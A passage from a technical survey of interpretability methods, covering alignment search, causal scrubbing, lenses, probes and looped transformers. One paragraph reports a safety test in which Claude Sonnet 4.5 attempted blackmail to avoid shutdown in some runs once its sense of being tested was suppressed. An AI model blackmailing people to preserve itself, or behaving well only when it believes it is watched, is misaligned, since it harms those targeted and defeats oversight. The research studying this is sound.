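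But $S$ does lie along the direction $d=(0.6,\,0.8)$. To swap only that direction, the researcher computes

$$h'=h_b+\big(d\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,d$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source states. They differ by (2.8, 5.4), and the product of this difference with $d$ is 6. Adding $6d$ to the base state gives (7.8, 5.4), and the output is now 12.

In a trained network, nobody knows $d$ in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it. DAS learns a rotation of activation space by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. The program supplies the right answer for each swap, such as 12 in the example, and training raises the probability that the patched network gives that answer. The researcher then measures the IIA on new pairs of inputs.

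Earlier work had searched through sets of neurons by brute force. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and returns true if both pairs match or neither does. The learned directions reached an IIA of 100%. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many directions a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* applied it to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model.

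### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention tests whether changing a variable changes the output. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, changes everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis and checks whether behaviour stays the same.

If one unit holds only $i+j$, then on the input (1, 2, 3) we can replace its value with the one it has on any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8). If the other unit holds only $k$, we can replace its value with the one it has on any input that ends in 3, such as (7, 7, 3). The output should still be 6. If the first unit really computed $i+1.1j$, the replacement would raise its value from 3.2 to 3.3 and change the output.

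In a transformer, researchers work backwards from the output and resample the inputs to each component in this way. Components that the hypothesis leaves out receive activity from random prompts. The hypothesis does better when the model keeps more of its performance.

The score means little unless we know how much the hypothesis allowed to change. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters to every component permits no replacements, so performance doesn't drop, but the hypothesis explains nothing. Scrubbing also combines signals from many prompts in one run, which could favour a worse hypothesis, much as Geng and colleagues found with circuits.

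### The dormant path

DAS rewards any direction that produces the right output when swapped, whatever route the change takes through the network. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how this can mislead, using a toy network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The third unit does the copying. The first is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

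Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as if $x$ itself had been replaced. The difference between the two inputs came from the disconnected unit and changed the output through the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small by using DAS to find a direction that carries the position of the names in the Mary and John task. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and that layer's MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

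| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the effect hardly depends on the disconnected part, which they defined there as the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the model. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect, which suggests that such a direction need not reflect anything the layer learned. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's output weights turn 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions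 of its activity are disconnected.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that nothing keeps earlier layers from using directions that later weights ignore, so even a genuine variable will usually have a disconnected part. Their example is the toy network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine. Removing the disconnected part shortens its direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the patch then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so this test would call the genuine direction illusory too.

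This toy network cannot show whether the test works, because the example depends on leaving the direction at its shorter length. Rescaling the direction to length 1 makes the patch give the full 5 again. The illusory direction also gives the full 5 after the same treatment, because the network's output depends on only one direction.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. In their own experiments, DAS reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream for the same variable, and about 85% in Alpaca. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing any answer, as when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had preferred to measure the logit difference because several components often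 share a signal, and three components that each shifted it by half its value would together change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only return the second fact's answer.

The results for GPT-2 small could mean either that the MLP has no role in carrying the position, or that it contains two subspaces that carry it and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely to occur in every MLP where they expect such directions. They concede that they treat heads and MLPs as natural units in their argument, and that rotating the toy network's hidden layer would make the illusory direction the genuine one. Both sides found the position in the residual stream. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply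 and the later conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

### Parts with more effect than the whole

In both columns of the table, the learned direction had a larger effect than the entire state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this happens. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the source and base states and $w$ is the gradient of the output measure, then patching along $d$ has an effect of approximately

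$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

The toy network is linear, so the formula is exact. With $w=(0,2,1)$ and $\Delta=(4,0,4)$, patching the whole state raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Patching only along the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ raises it by 8.3. A method that rewarded the largest change would choose that direction, and the network would return 9.3 instead of copying 5.

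Tanyel and Ayvaz found similar excesses throughout six small language models. They trained DAS directions at 18,221 sites, each a region of the sentence at one layer, using the usual objective, making the source's answer more probable. At 16,489 of these sites, patching the learned direction changed the output significantly more than patching the whole state did. At 4,300 sites, patching the direction had an effect even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input.

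The comparison is cleaner at the last state before the output, because copying that state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. Across 14 models, the median effect of the DAS directions there was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the effect of changing the input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the effect of changing the input, the median difference was only 3.0%, so most of the excess comes from the training objective.

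The extra effect is no evidence that a direction isolates a variable more cleanly. It doesn't show that the direction is wrong either, since the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept in the residual stream also has an extra effect.

### Maps without limits

Swapping directions assumes that a network stores variables along straight lines. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some variables may be stored in other ways. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any invertible map between the network's states and the program's variables is allowed, then any network that solves a task matches any program that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The same network could then match both a program that repeats one step and a program that never repeats a step.

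Two of the assumptions explain why. Each layer's state must identify the input uniquely, and each layer must be able to produce every possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the state and compute whatever variable the program uses. After the swap, it can select a state that makes the network give the required answer. The theorem doesn't apply to the adding network with two hidden units, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same state and no map could recover $j+k$ from it. Ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely meet the first assumption.

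Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. For indirect object identification, they used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a program that first decides which of two orders the names follow. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the equality task, the most complex maps exceeded 80% in a small network with random weights. In the trained version, linear maps found the program's variables much less accurately in the third layer than in earlier ones, while nonlinear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the type of map. The IIA for one program stayed near 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

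The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting, and nothing guarantees that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But they measured IIA on pairs held out from training, so the maps they learned did more than memorise examples.

Using only linear maps avoids much of the problem. Pythia-410M begins to do the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, including before the model had learned anything. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. A network with random weights is therefore a useful control, since a map that succeeds there must be computing much of the answer itself. Even linear methods sometimes score above chance on such networks.

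But the control doesn't show that the trained model stores its variables linearly. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a variable, and one who allows complex maps may mistake the map's computation for the network's. The same problem arose with probes, and Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never resolved it.

### States the network never produces

Even a swap along the right direction may produce a state that no real input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a class of inputs whose states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the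 axes.

They then tested three methods in real models: adding the average difference between two classes to a state, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it from learned features, and Boundless DAS. All three produced states that differed from natural ones more than natural states differed from each other.

Such a departure can be harmless. If the next weight matrix maps the change to zero, nothing after that matrix is affected. Similarly, if a variable affects behaviour only through its sign, an unusual combination of values makes no difference as long as the sign is right. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't alter the final answer could still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer.

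Other departures activate paths that no natural input uses. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which the natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One hidden unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 on all four states. Adding the average of class A minus the average of class B to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now answers A only because this unit outputs 0.5, although the intervention appears to confirm that the average difference carries the class.

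The damage may also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate context value favours a third class, C, but in ordinary runs it does so only when it exceeds 1. After the intervention, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. An experimenter who tested only low values would miss the damage.

The same concern applies to the dormant path. A dormant direction hardly varies across natural inputs, so activating it moves the network away from the states that natural inputs produce.

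As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the alignment to keep altered states close to natural ones. For each swap, they average natural states in which the variables have the values the swap should produce, and penalise the altered state's distance from that average. Adding a small penalty to Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model brought the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing the IIA.

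In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained the alignment on this distance alone instead of on the network's answers. A measure of the difference between altered and natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, but the IIA stayed above 99% with both methods, so it would not have revealed the improvement. When they applied alignments trained on one group of classes to another group, the alignments that had produced less natural states in training tended to do worse. They caution that smaller departures from natural states reduce the risk of activating a hidden path but do not rule it out.

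## Decoding intermediate states

Unlike ablation and patching, decoding does not change the run. It turns an intermediate state into a ranked list of words, a label or a sentence. This is quick, and it can suggest hypotheses that nobody would have thought to test by patching. But the more a decoder has learned, the harder it is to tell whether its output reflects the state or what the decoder itself has learned.

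### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The last step of a transformer already turns a state into scores for words. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that step early. It takes the state after layer $\ell$ and passes it straight to the final layer normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

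The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. The method has no fitted parameters, so the readout depends only on the state and the model's own output weights. It assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network and at the end. This assumption is reasonable in the last layers, where the state is nearly final, but often fails in earlier ones.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for the difference with a trained matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

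$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output from a middle layer, but it can do that without showing what the model is computing at that layer.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the logit lens and the tuned lens in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. One question required the model to think of Mars before answering "red". The logit lens showed both words in the later layers, but before layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

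In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, which leaves a state unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues removed $b_\ell$, the tuned lens's readout became almost the same as the logit lens's. Since $b_\ell$ is the same for every prompt, the tuned lens's advantage in these layers came entirely from the decoder.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a third lens, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which measures what a state causes instead of learning to predict the output. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it gives the rate at which each coordinate of a later state changes with each coordinate of an earlier one. Attribution patching uses such derivatives on one prompt at a time, whereas the J-lens averages them over many prompts, over source positions $t$, and over all target positions $t'$ from $t$ onward:

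$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\geq t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity, this is the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, but in their tests 10 texts were enough to beat the other two lenses. The averaging is meant to separate what a state generally makes the model likely to say, now or later, from its effect in one particular context.

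Each token has a lens vector $v=J_\ell^{\top}u$, where $u$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Before normalisation, the token's score is the dot product $v\cdot h_\ell$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) notes that $v$ is also the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest, on average over contexts. Researchers can therefore use the same vector to read a concept and to change it.

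Suppose a later layer copies a token's score from another position, and the state we are decoding contains a number that always equals that score but that nothing downstream uses. A trained map can use this number to predict the score perfectly, but the J-lens gives it no weight because the derivative with respect to it is zero.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the two approaches can also coincide. If the states have a Gaussian distribution and the later state is a function $f$ of the earlier one, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction:

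$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

For example, if $h$ is a single number with a standard normal distribution and $f(h)=h^3$, the average derivative and the slope of the best line are both 3. If $h$ is always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the slope is 1. Real states are not exactly Gaussian, and later layers are not linear. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both sources of error were larger in layers further from the output, which may explain why the J-lens works poorly in early layers. The theorem also leaves out the other positions that influence the later state, so it does not show that the J-lens is equivalent to a map trained on real outputs.

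Averaging hides large differences between positions. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour, and others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. Averaging over only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians recovered intermediate concepts better than averaging over all positions.

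### Reading and changing unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on six kinds of prompt that require the model to work out a known concept that appears neither in the prompt nor as the next word. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step factual questions. The tuned lens did worst. At predicting the next token, however, the tuned lens did best and the J-lens worst through most of the network.

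In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens output was mostly noise in the first third of the layers, concepts related to the task in the middle layers, and the next token in the last few. When the larger Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

To find out whether the model uses such intermediate results, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. Let the columns of $V$ be the lens vectors of the two concepts. The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives their coordinates $c=V^{+}h$, the amount of each vector in the state, and $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates:

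$$h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Suppose the vectors are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and the state is $(5.6,\,0.8,\,2)$. The state's coordinates along the two vectors are 5 and 1. Swapping them gives $(4,4,2)$, which leaves the third number unchanged. The dot product of the original state with the second vector is 4, although its coordinate is only 1, because the two vectors overlap. A concept can therefore score high in the readout partly because a related concept is present.

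For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, similar swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the concepts took effect about 17% earlier in depth than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. If the vector for "spider" simply contained part of the answer 8, both swaps should work at the same depth.

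Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different parts of the network read the same vector. They replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was weakly present in the readout, as number words often were.

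Typically only about 25 lens vectors are active at one position. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that can be built from a few lens vectors with no negative weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's states. To test how much it matters, they made a vector for each concept without using the lens, by averaging states over prompts about that concept, and split each vector into its J-space part and the rest. In one experiment, the model had to name an item it had been asked to think of, and in the other it answered two-step questions.

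| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their ordinary values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part contained only 6% to 7% of the concept vectors' variance in the first experiment and 10% to 15% in the second. The naming result follows partly from the method, because lens vectors are the directions that most affect the model's output. The two-step result is stronger evidence, since the model never outputs the swapped concept.

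Removing the ten strongest lens vectors at every position affected some tasks much more than others. The heaviest form of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely reduced it on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a proposed hub that makes information available to many processes in the brain. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

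They also used the lens to examine a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never did so in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it stated that the situation was a test. After they removed lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it said this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The directions found with the lens therefore affected the model's behaviour, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

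### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

A J-lens readout describes what a state does on average, which may differ from what it does on a given prompt. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all four. When they replaced the "Spanish" representation with the "French" one, the model identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The model therefore used that representation only for the first two tasks.

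The opposite happened when the model continued a text with lines of fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right places, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke the lines, so the line-breaking computation probably represents the length in a form this lens does not detect.

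For several reasons, a J-lens may miss information that is present. It cannot show content that does not affect its target, such as the unused number in the earlier example. It can also miss content that matters on every prompt if that content raises a token's score in half the contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, because the effects average to zero. Like attribution patching, it relies on derivatives, so it may underestimate effects that pass through attention. Finally, the basic lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it shows "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to recognise that they belong together.

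Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack concepts the model could put into words or hold them in a form the J-lens cannot read. A variant called the R-lens gives some support to the second explanation. It leaves the model's forward pass unchanged but uses different rules for the backward pass, which can change the directions that stand out, especially in early layers (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026). *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that the R-lens gives fewer irrelevant tokens and finds some intermediate concepts earlier than the J-lens.

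What a lens reads also depends on its target. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found that in one model that repeats its layers, a lens aimed at the final state showed punctuation, while one with a nearer target showed meaningful content. Even in an ordinary model, overall measures can understate what a lens can read. Across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, the lens's top token matched the model's final choice only 2% of the time. But on a prompt about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, the lens recovered "Italy", which was not in the prompt. Wang and Reid therefore judge a readout by whether it improves the rank of a specific concept and by whether changing the state along the concept's direction has the predicted effect.

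A concept can also rank high in the readout without belonging to the small set of vectors that best reconstructs the state. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.24 between a concept's rank and its weight in such a reconstruction. The weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of the states. One possible reason is that lens vectors overlap, as in the numerical example.

### Probes and their controls

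Researchers can use probes to look for properties that have no single-word name, such as a word's grammatical role. They have to choose the property and supply labelled examples, and a flexible probe may learn the task from those examples instead of reading the answer from the state.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in 2019. To check a probe for parts of speech, they give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. They then train the same kind of probe to predict these random labels. This is called a control task. The language model cannot have learned the labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The measure of interest is the probe's selectivity:

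$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points. Because it can memorise so well, its 97% is weak evidence of how the model represents grammar. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 65% gives better evidence that the grammatical information is easy to read from the state.

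High selectivity still does not show that the model uses the information. Testing this requires removing the information, as Elazar and colleagues do in amnesic probing. They train a linear probe for a property, remove the direction it uses from every state, and repeat with new probes until none does better than guessing. Removing many directions can harm the model whatever information they carry, so the researchers compare the result with that of removing the same number of random directions.

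Removing the directions that linear probes use to identify a property has the usual difficulties of ablation, and those directions may also encode related information. If nouns in the data are often subjects, for instance, removing the directions that identify nouns may also remove some of the information that identifies subjects. A property that linear probes can no longer find may still be present in a nonlinear form that later layers can use.

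### Decoders that answer in sentences

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses a language model to decode intermediate states into ordinary text. The researcher takes a state from one run and patches it into a second run, using a prompt written to make the model describe or repeat whatever is at that position. This is a form of activation patching and needs no extra training. The model's answer can depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the state.

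Other decoders are trained for this task. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about a state. In a natural-language autoencoder, one part writes a description of the state and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods can express relations between concepts, while their lens might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. But these methods take much more compute to run and are more likely to describe content that is not in the state.

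Such inventions can be hard to detect because the decoder can supply facts it learned in training. If a state contains only "France" and "capital", the decoder may output "Paris" even though the model has not yet computed it. Accurate reconstruction does not rule this out, since the part that rebuilds the state may ignore an invented detail. One control is to give the decoder the original prompt's text without the state. If its answers are just as good, they may have been inferred rather than read from the state. Another is to replace the state with one from a different prompt and check that the answer changes to match.

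Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem when they used Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of known circuits. The model showed signs of having memorised at least one published analysis, and it could guess others from superficial clues without relying on its experiments. Agreement with a known explanation is therefore weak evidence that a language model derived its explanation from the network.

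### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time tested so many brain regions, without correcting for the number of tests, that some passed the threshold for a response by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks by running a complete analysis on a network that has no relevant mechanism. One test used a version of BERT with random weights and the task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The analysis averaged the token states in each of 300 sentences. Several components of these averages correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% threshold, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

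Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because the states may really contain the information. Even a network with random weights gives each word its own vector, so the average still reflects whether a sentence contains words like "awful", and a probe can learn which sentiment those words indicate. The result would then show that someone can read the sentiment from the states, but not that the network had computed it.

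Other studies have found plausible-looking features and circuits in random networks, as well as the causal abstractions that Sutter and colleagues describe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing each finding with the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If $n$ of $B$ randomised versions score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{n+1}{B+1}$$

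With 20 randomised versions, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In tests on probes, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

Randomising all the weights tests whether a result depends on training, while randomising one block tests whether it depends on what that block learned. Rotating the states at random makes no difference to a linear probe trained on the rotated states, because it can find the information in its new direction, but it should disrupt a lens that relies on the original directions. None of these comparisons shows that the network uses the information, so a readout that passes them still needs to be tested with an intervention.

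### Pairing a readout with an intervention

The checks in this section can be combined into one procedure. The question about the animal that spins webs serves as the example.

1. **Make a prediction.** Choose prompts in which the concept appears in neither the text nor the answer. Before running the experiment, write down how the answer should change. If "ant" replaces "spider", the answer should change from 8 to 6.
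2. **Decode the state.** Compare the concept's rank with chance, which is about half the size of the vocabulary, and with its rank on prompts that have nothing to do with it. For a trained decoder, add a control task or a randomised network.
3. **Find the two directions.** For a J-lens, these are the lens vectors of "spider" and "ant". A linear probe supplies a direction through its weights. A sentence supplies none, but averaging states over prompts about each concept and subtracting the overall average gives one.
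4. **Swap the coordinates.** Leave the rest of the state unchanged and let the later layers recompute. Look for the predicted answer, since many kinds of damage could make the model stop saying 8.
5. **Try other directions.** Make an equally large change in a random direction to see whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Then swap the answers "8" and "6" directly at different layers. If "spider" is an intermediate step, swapping it should work at earlier layers than swapping the answers.
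6. **Test what the decoder leaves out.** Find a vector for the concept without using the decoder, and swap only the part that the decoder does not read. If this changes the answer, repeat it while holding the decoded coordinates at their ordinary values. Any effect that disappears must have passed through the decoded directions.
7. **Investigate a negative result.** If the first swap does nothing, try it at more layers and positions, because later components may write the original concept back into the stream. The model may also spread the concept over several directions. In one of Wang and Reid's experiments, ablating a single direction had no apparent effect, but ablating ten did.

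## What changes when a computation is iterated

In the experiments described so far, each component runs once per forward pass. In a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, the state goes through the same block of layers several times before the model predicts a token. One attention head may run 4 or 32 times with the same weights, so an experimenter has to decide which of those runs to change.

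Looping adds computation without adding parameters. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model with 770 million parameters that did about as well on one set of benchmarks as an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion. OpenAI uses looping in part of its Astra model, according to Kahn's (2026) *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* Researchers at the company say they limited its use so that the model's written reasoning stays legible. Several safety experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other developers taking the technique further.

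### The unrolled graph

The causal graph of an ordinary transformer has no loops, so changing one node affects only the nodes after it. If each component of a looped block were a single node, the graph would contain loops, because a head's output can feed back into the same head. The graph is therefore unrolled, with a separate node for each iteration of each component, even though the iterations share weights. Every arrow then leads from an earlier node to a later one, and the definitions of ablation, patching and path patching apply as before.

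Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, call each execution of a layer a virtual layer. Two layers that run eight times give 16 virtual layers. For a model with two ordinary layers followed by a loop of four, Wang and Reid number the virtual layers in the loop as

$$v=2+4k+i$$

where $k$ is the iteration and $i$ is the layer's place in the loop, both counted from 0. The third layer of the loop in its fifth iteration is therefore virtual layer 2 + 4·4 + 2 = 20.

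### Carry loops and re-read loops

Looped models differ in how the prompt reaches the later iterations. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, distinguish two designs. In a carry loop, the prompt enters once and afterwards survives only in the state. In a re-read loop, the model supplies an encoding of the prompt again at every iteration. If $h_t$ is the state at all token positions after iteration $t$, $e$ is the encoded prompt and $f$ is the looped block, the two designs are

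$$\text{carry:}\quad h_0=e,\quad h_{t+1}=f(h_t)$$

$$\text{re-read:}\quad h_0\ \text{random},\quad h_{t+1}=f(h_t,e)$$

Overwriting the whole state in a carry loop destroys the only copy of the prompt. In a re-read loop, the next iteration receives the prompt again and may repair the damage.

Ouro is a carry loop. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, loop the model's entire stack of layers, 24 in the smaller version and 48 in the larger one. They began training with eight loops, but the loss became unstable, so they reduced the number to four. The model predicts the next token after every loop, and training uses all of these predictions:

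$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{4}p(t)\,\ell^{(t)}-\beta H(p)$$

Here $\ell^{(t)}$ is the prediction loss after loop $t$, and $p(t)$ is the probability that a trained exit gate assigns to stopping there. The entropy $H(p)$ is larger when the gate spreads its probability over more loops, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without this term, the last loop would receive more of the training signal and improve faster, so the gate would assign it still more probability.

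Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), uses two layers to encode the prompt, loops a block of four layers, and uses two more layers to turn the final state into a prediction. It is a re-read loop because a learned matrix combines the current state with the encoded prompt at each iteration. The paper compares this to gradient descent, which needs the data as well as the current estimate at every step.

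In training, the number of iterations varied at random around a mean of 32. Only the prediction after the last iteration counted towards the loss, and the gradients went back through only the last eight iterations. But the last iteration might be the 15th in one training step and the 40th in another, so the final layers had to learn to decode states from many different iterations.

Parcae, the model that Prairie and colleagues trained, is also a re-read loop. It loops the middle third of its layers and has the update rule

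$$h_{t+1}=\bar{A}h_t+\bar{B}e+\bar{R}(h_t,e)$$

where $\bar{R}$ contains the attention and MLP layers. In some earlier looped models, the state grew with every iteration until training failed. Prairie and colleagues prevent this by constraining $\bar{A}$ so that it always shrinks the old state.

| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn | Parcae-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers before, inside and after the loop | 0, 48, 0 | 2, 4, 2 | 8, 8, 8 |
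| Iterations in training | 4 (8 at first) | Random, mean 32 | Random, mean 8 |
| Virtual layers at that number | 192 | 132 | 80 |
| Prompt | Enters once | Returns at every iteration | Returns at every iteration |
| Starting state | Token embeddings | Random | Random |
| Predictions used in the loss | After every loop | After the last iteration | After the last iteration |
| Trained exit gate | Yes | No | No |

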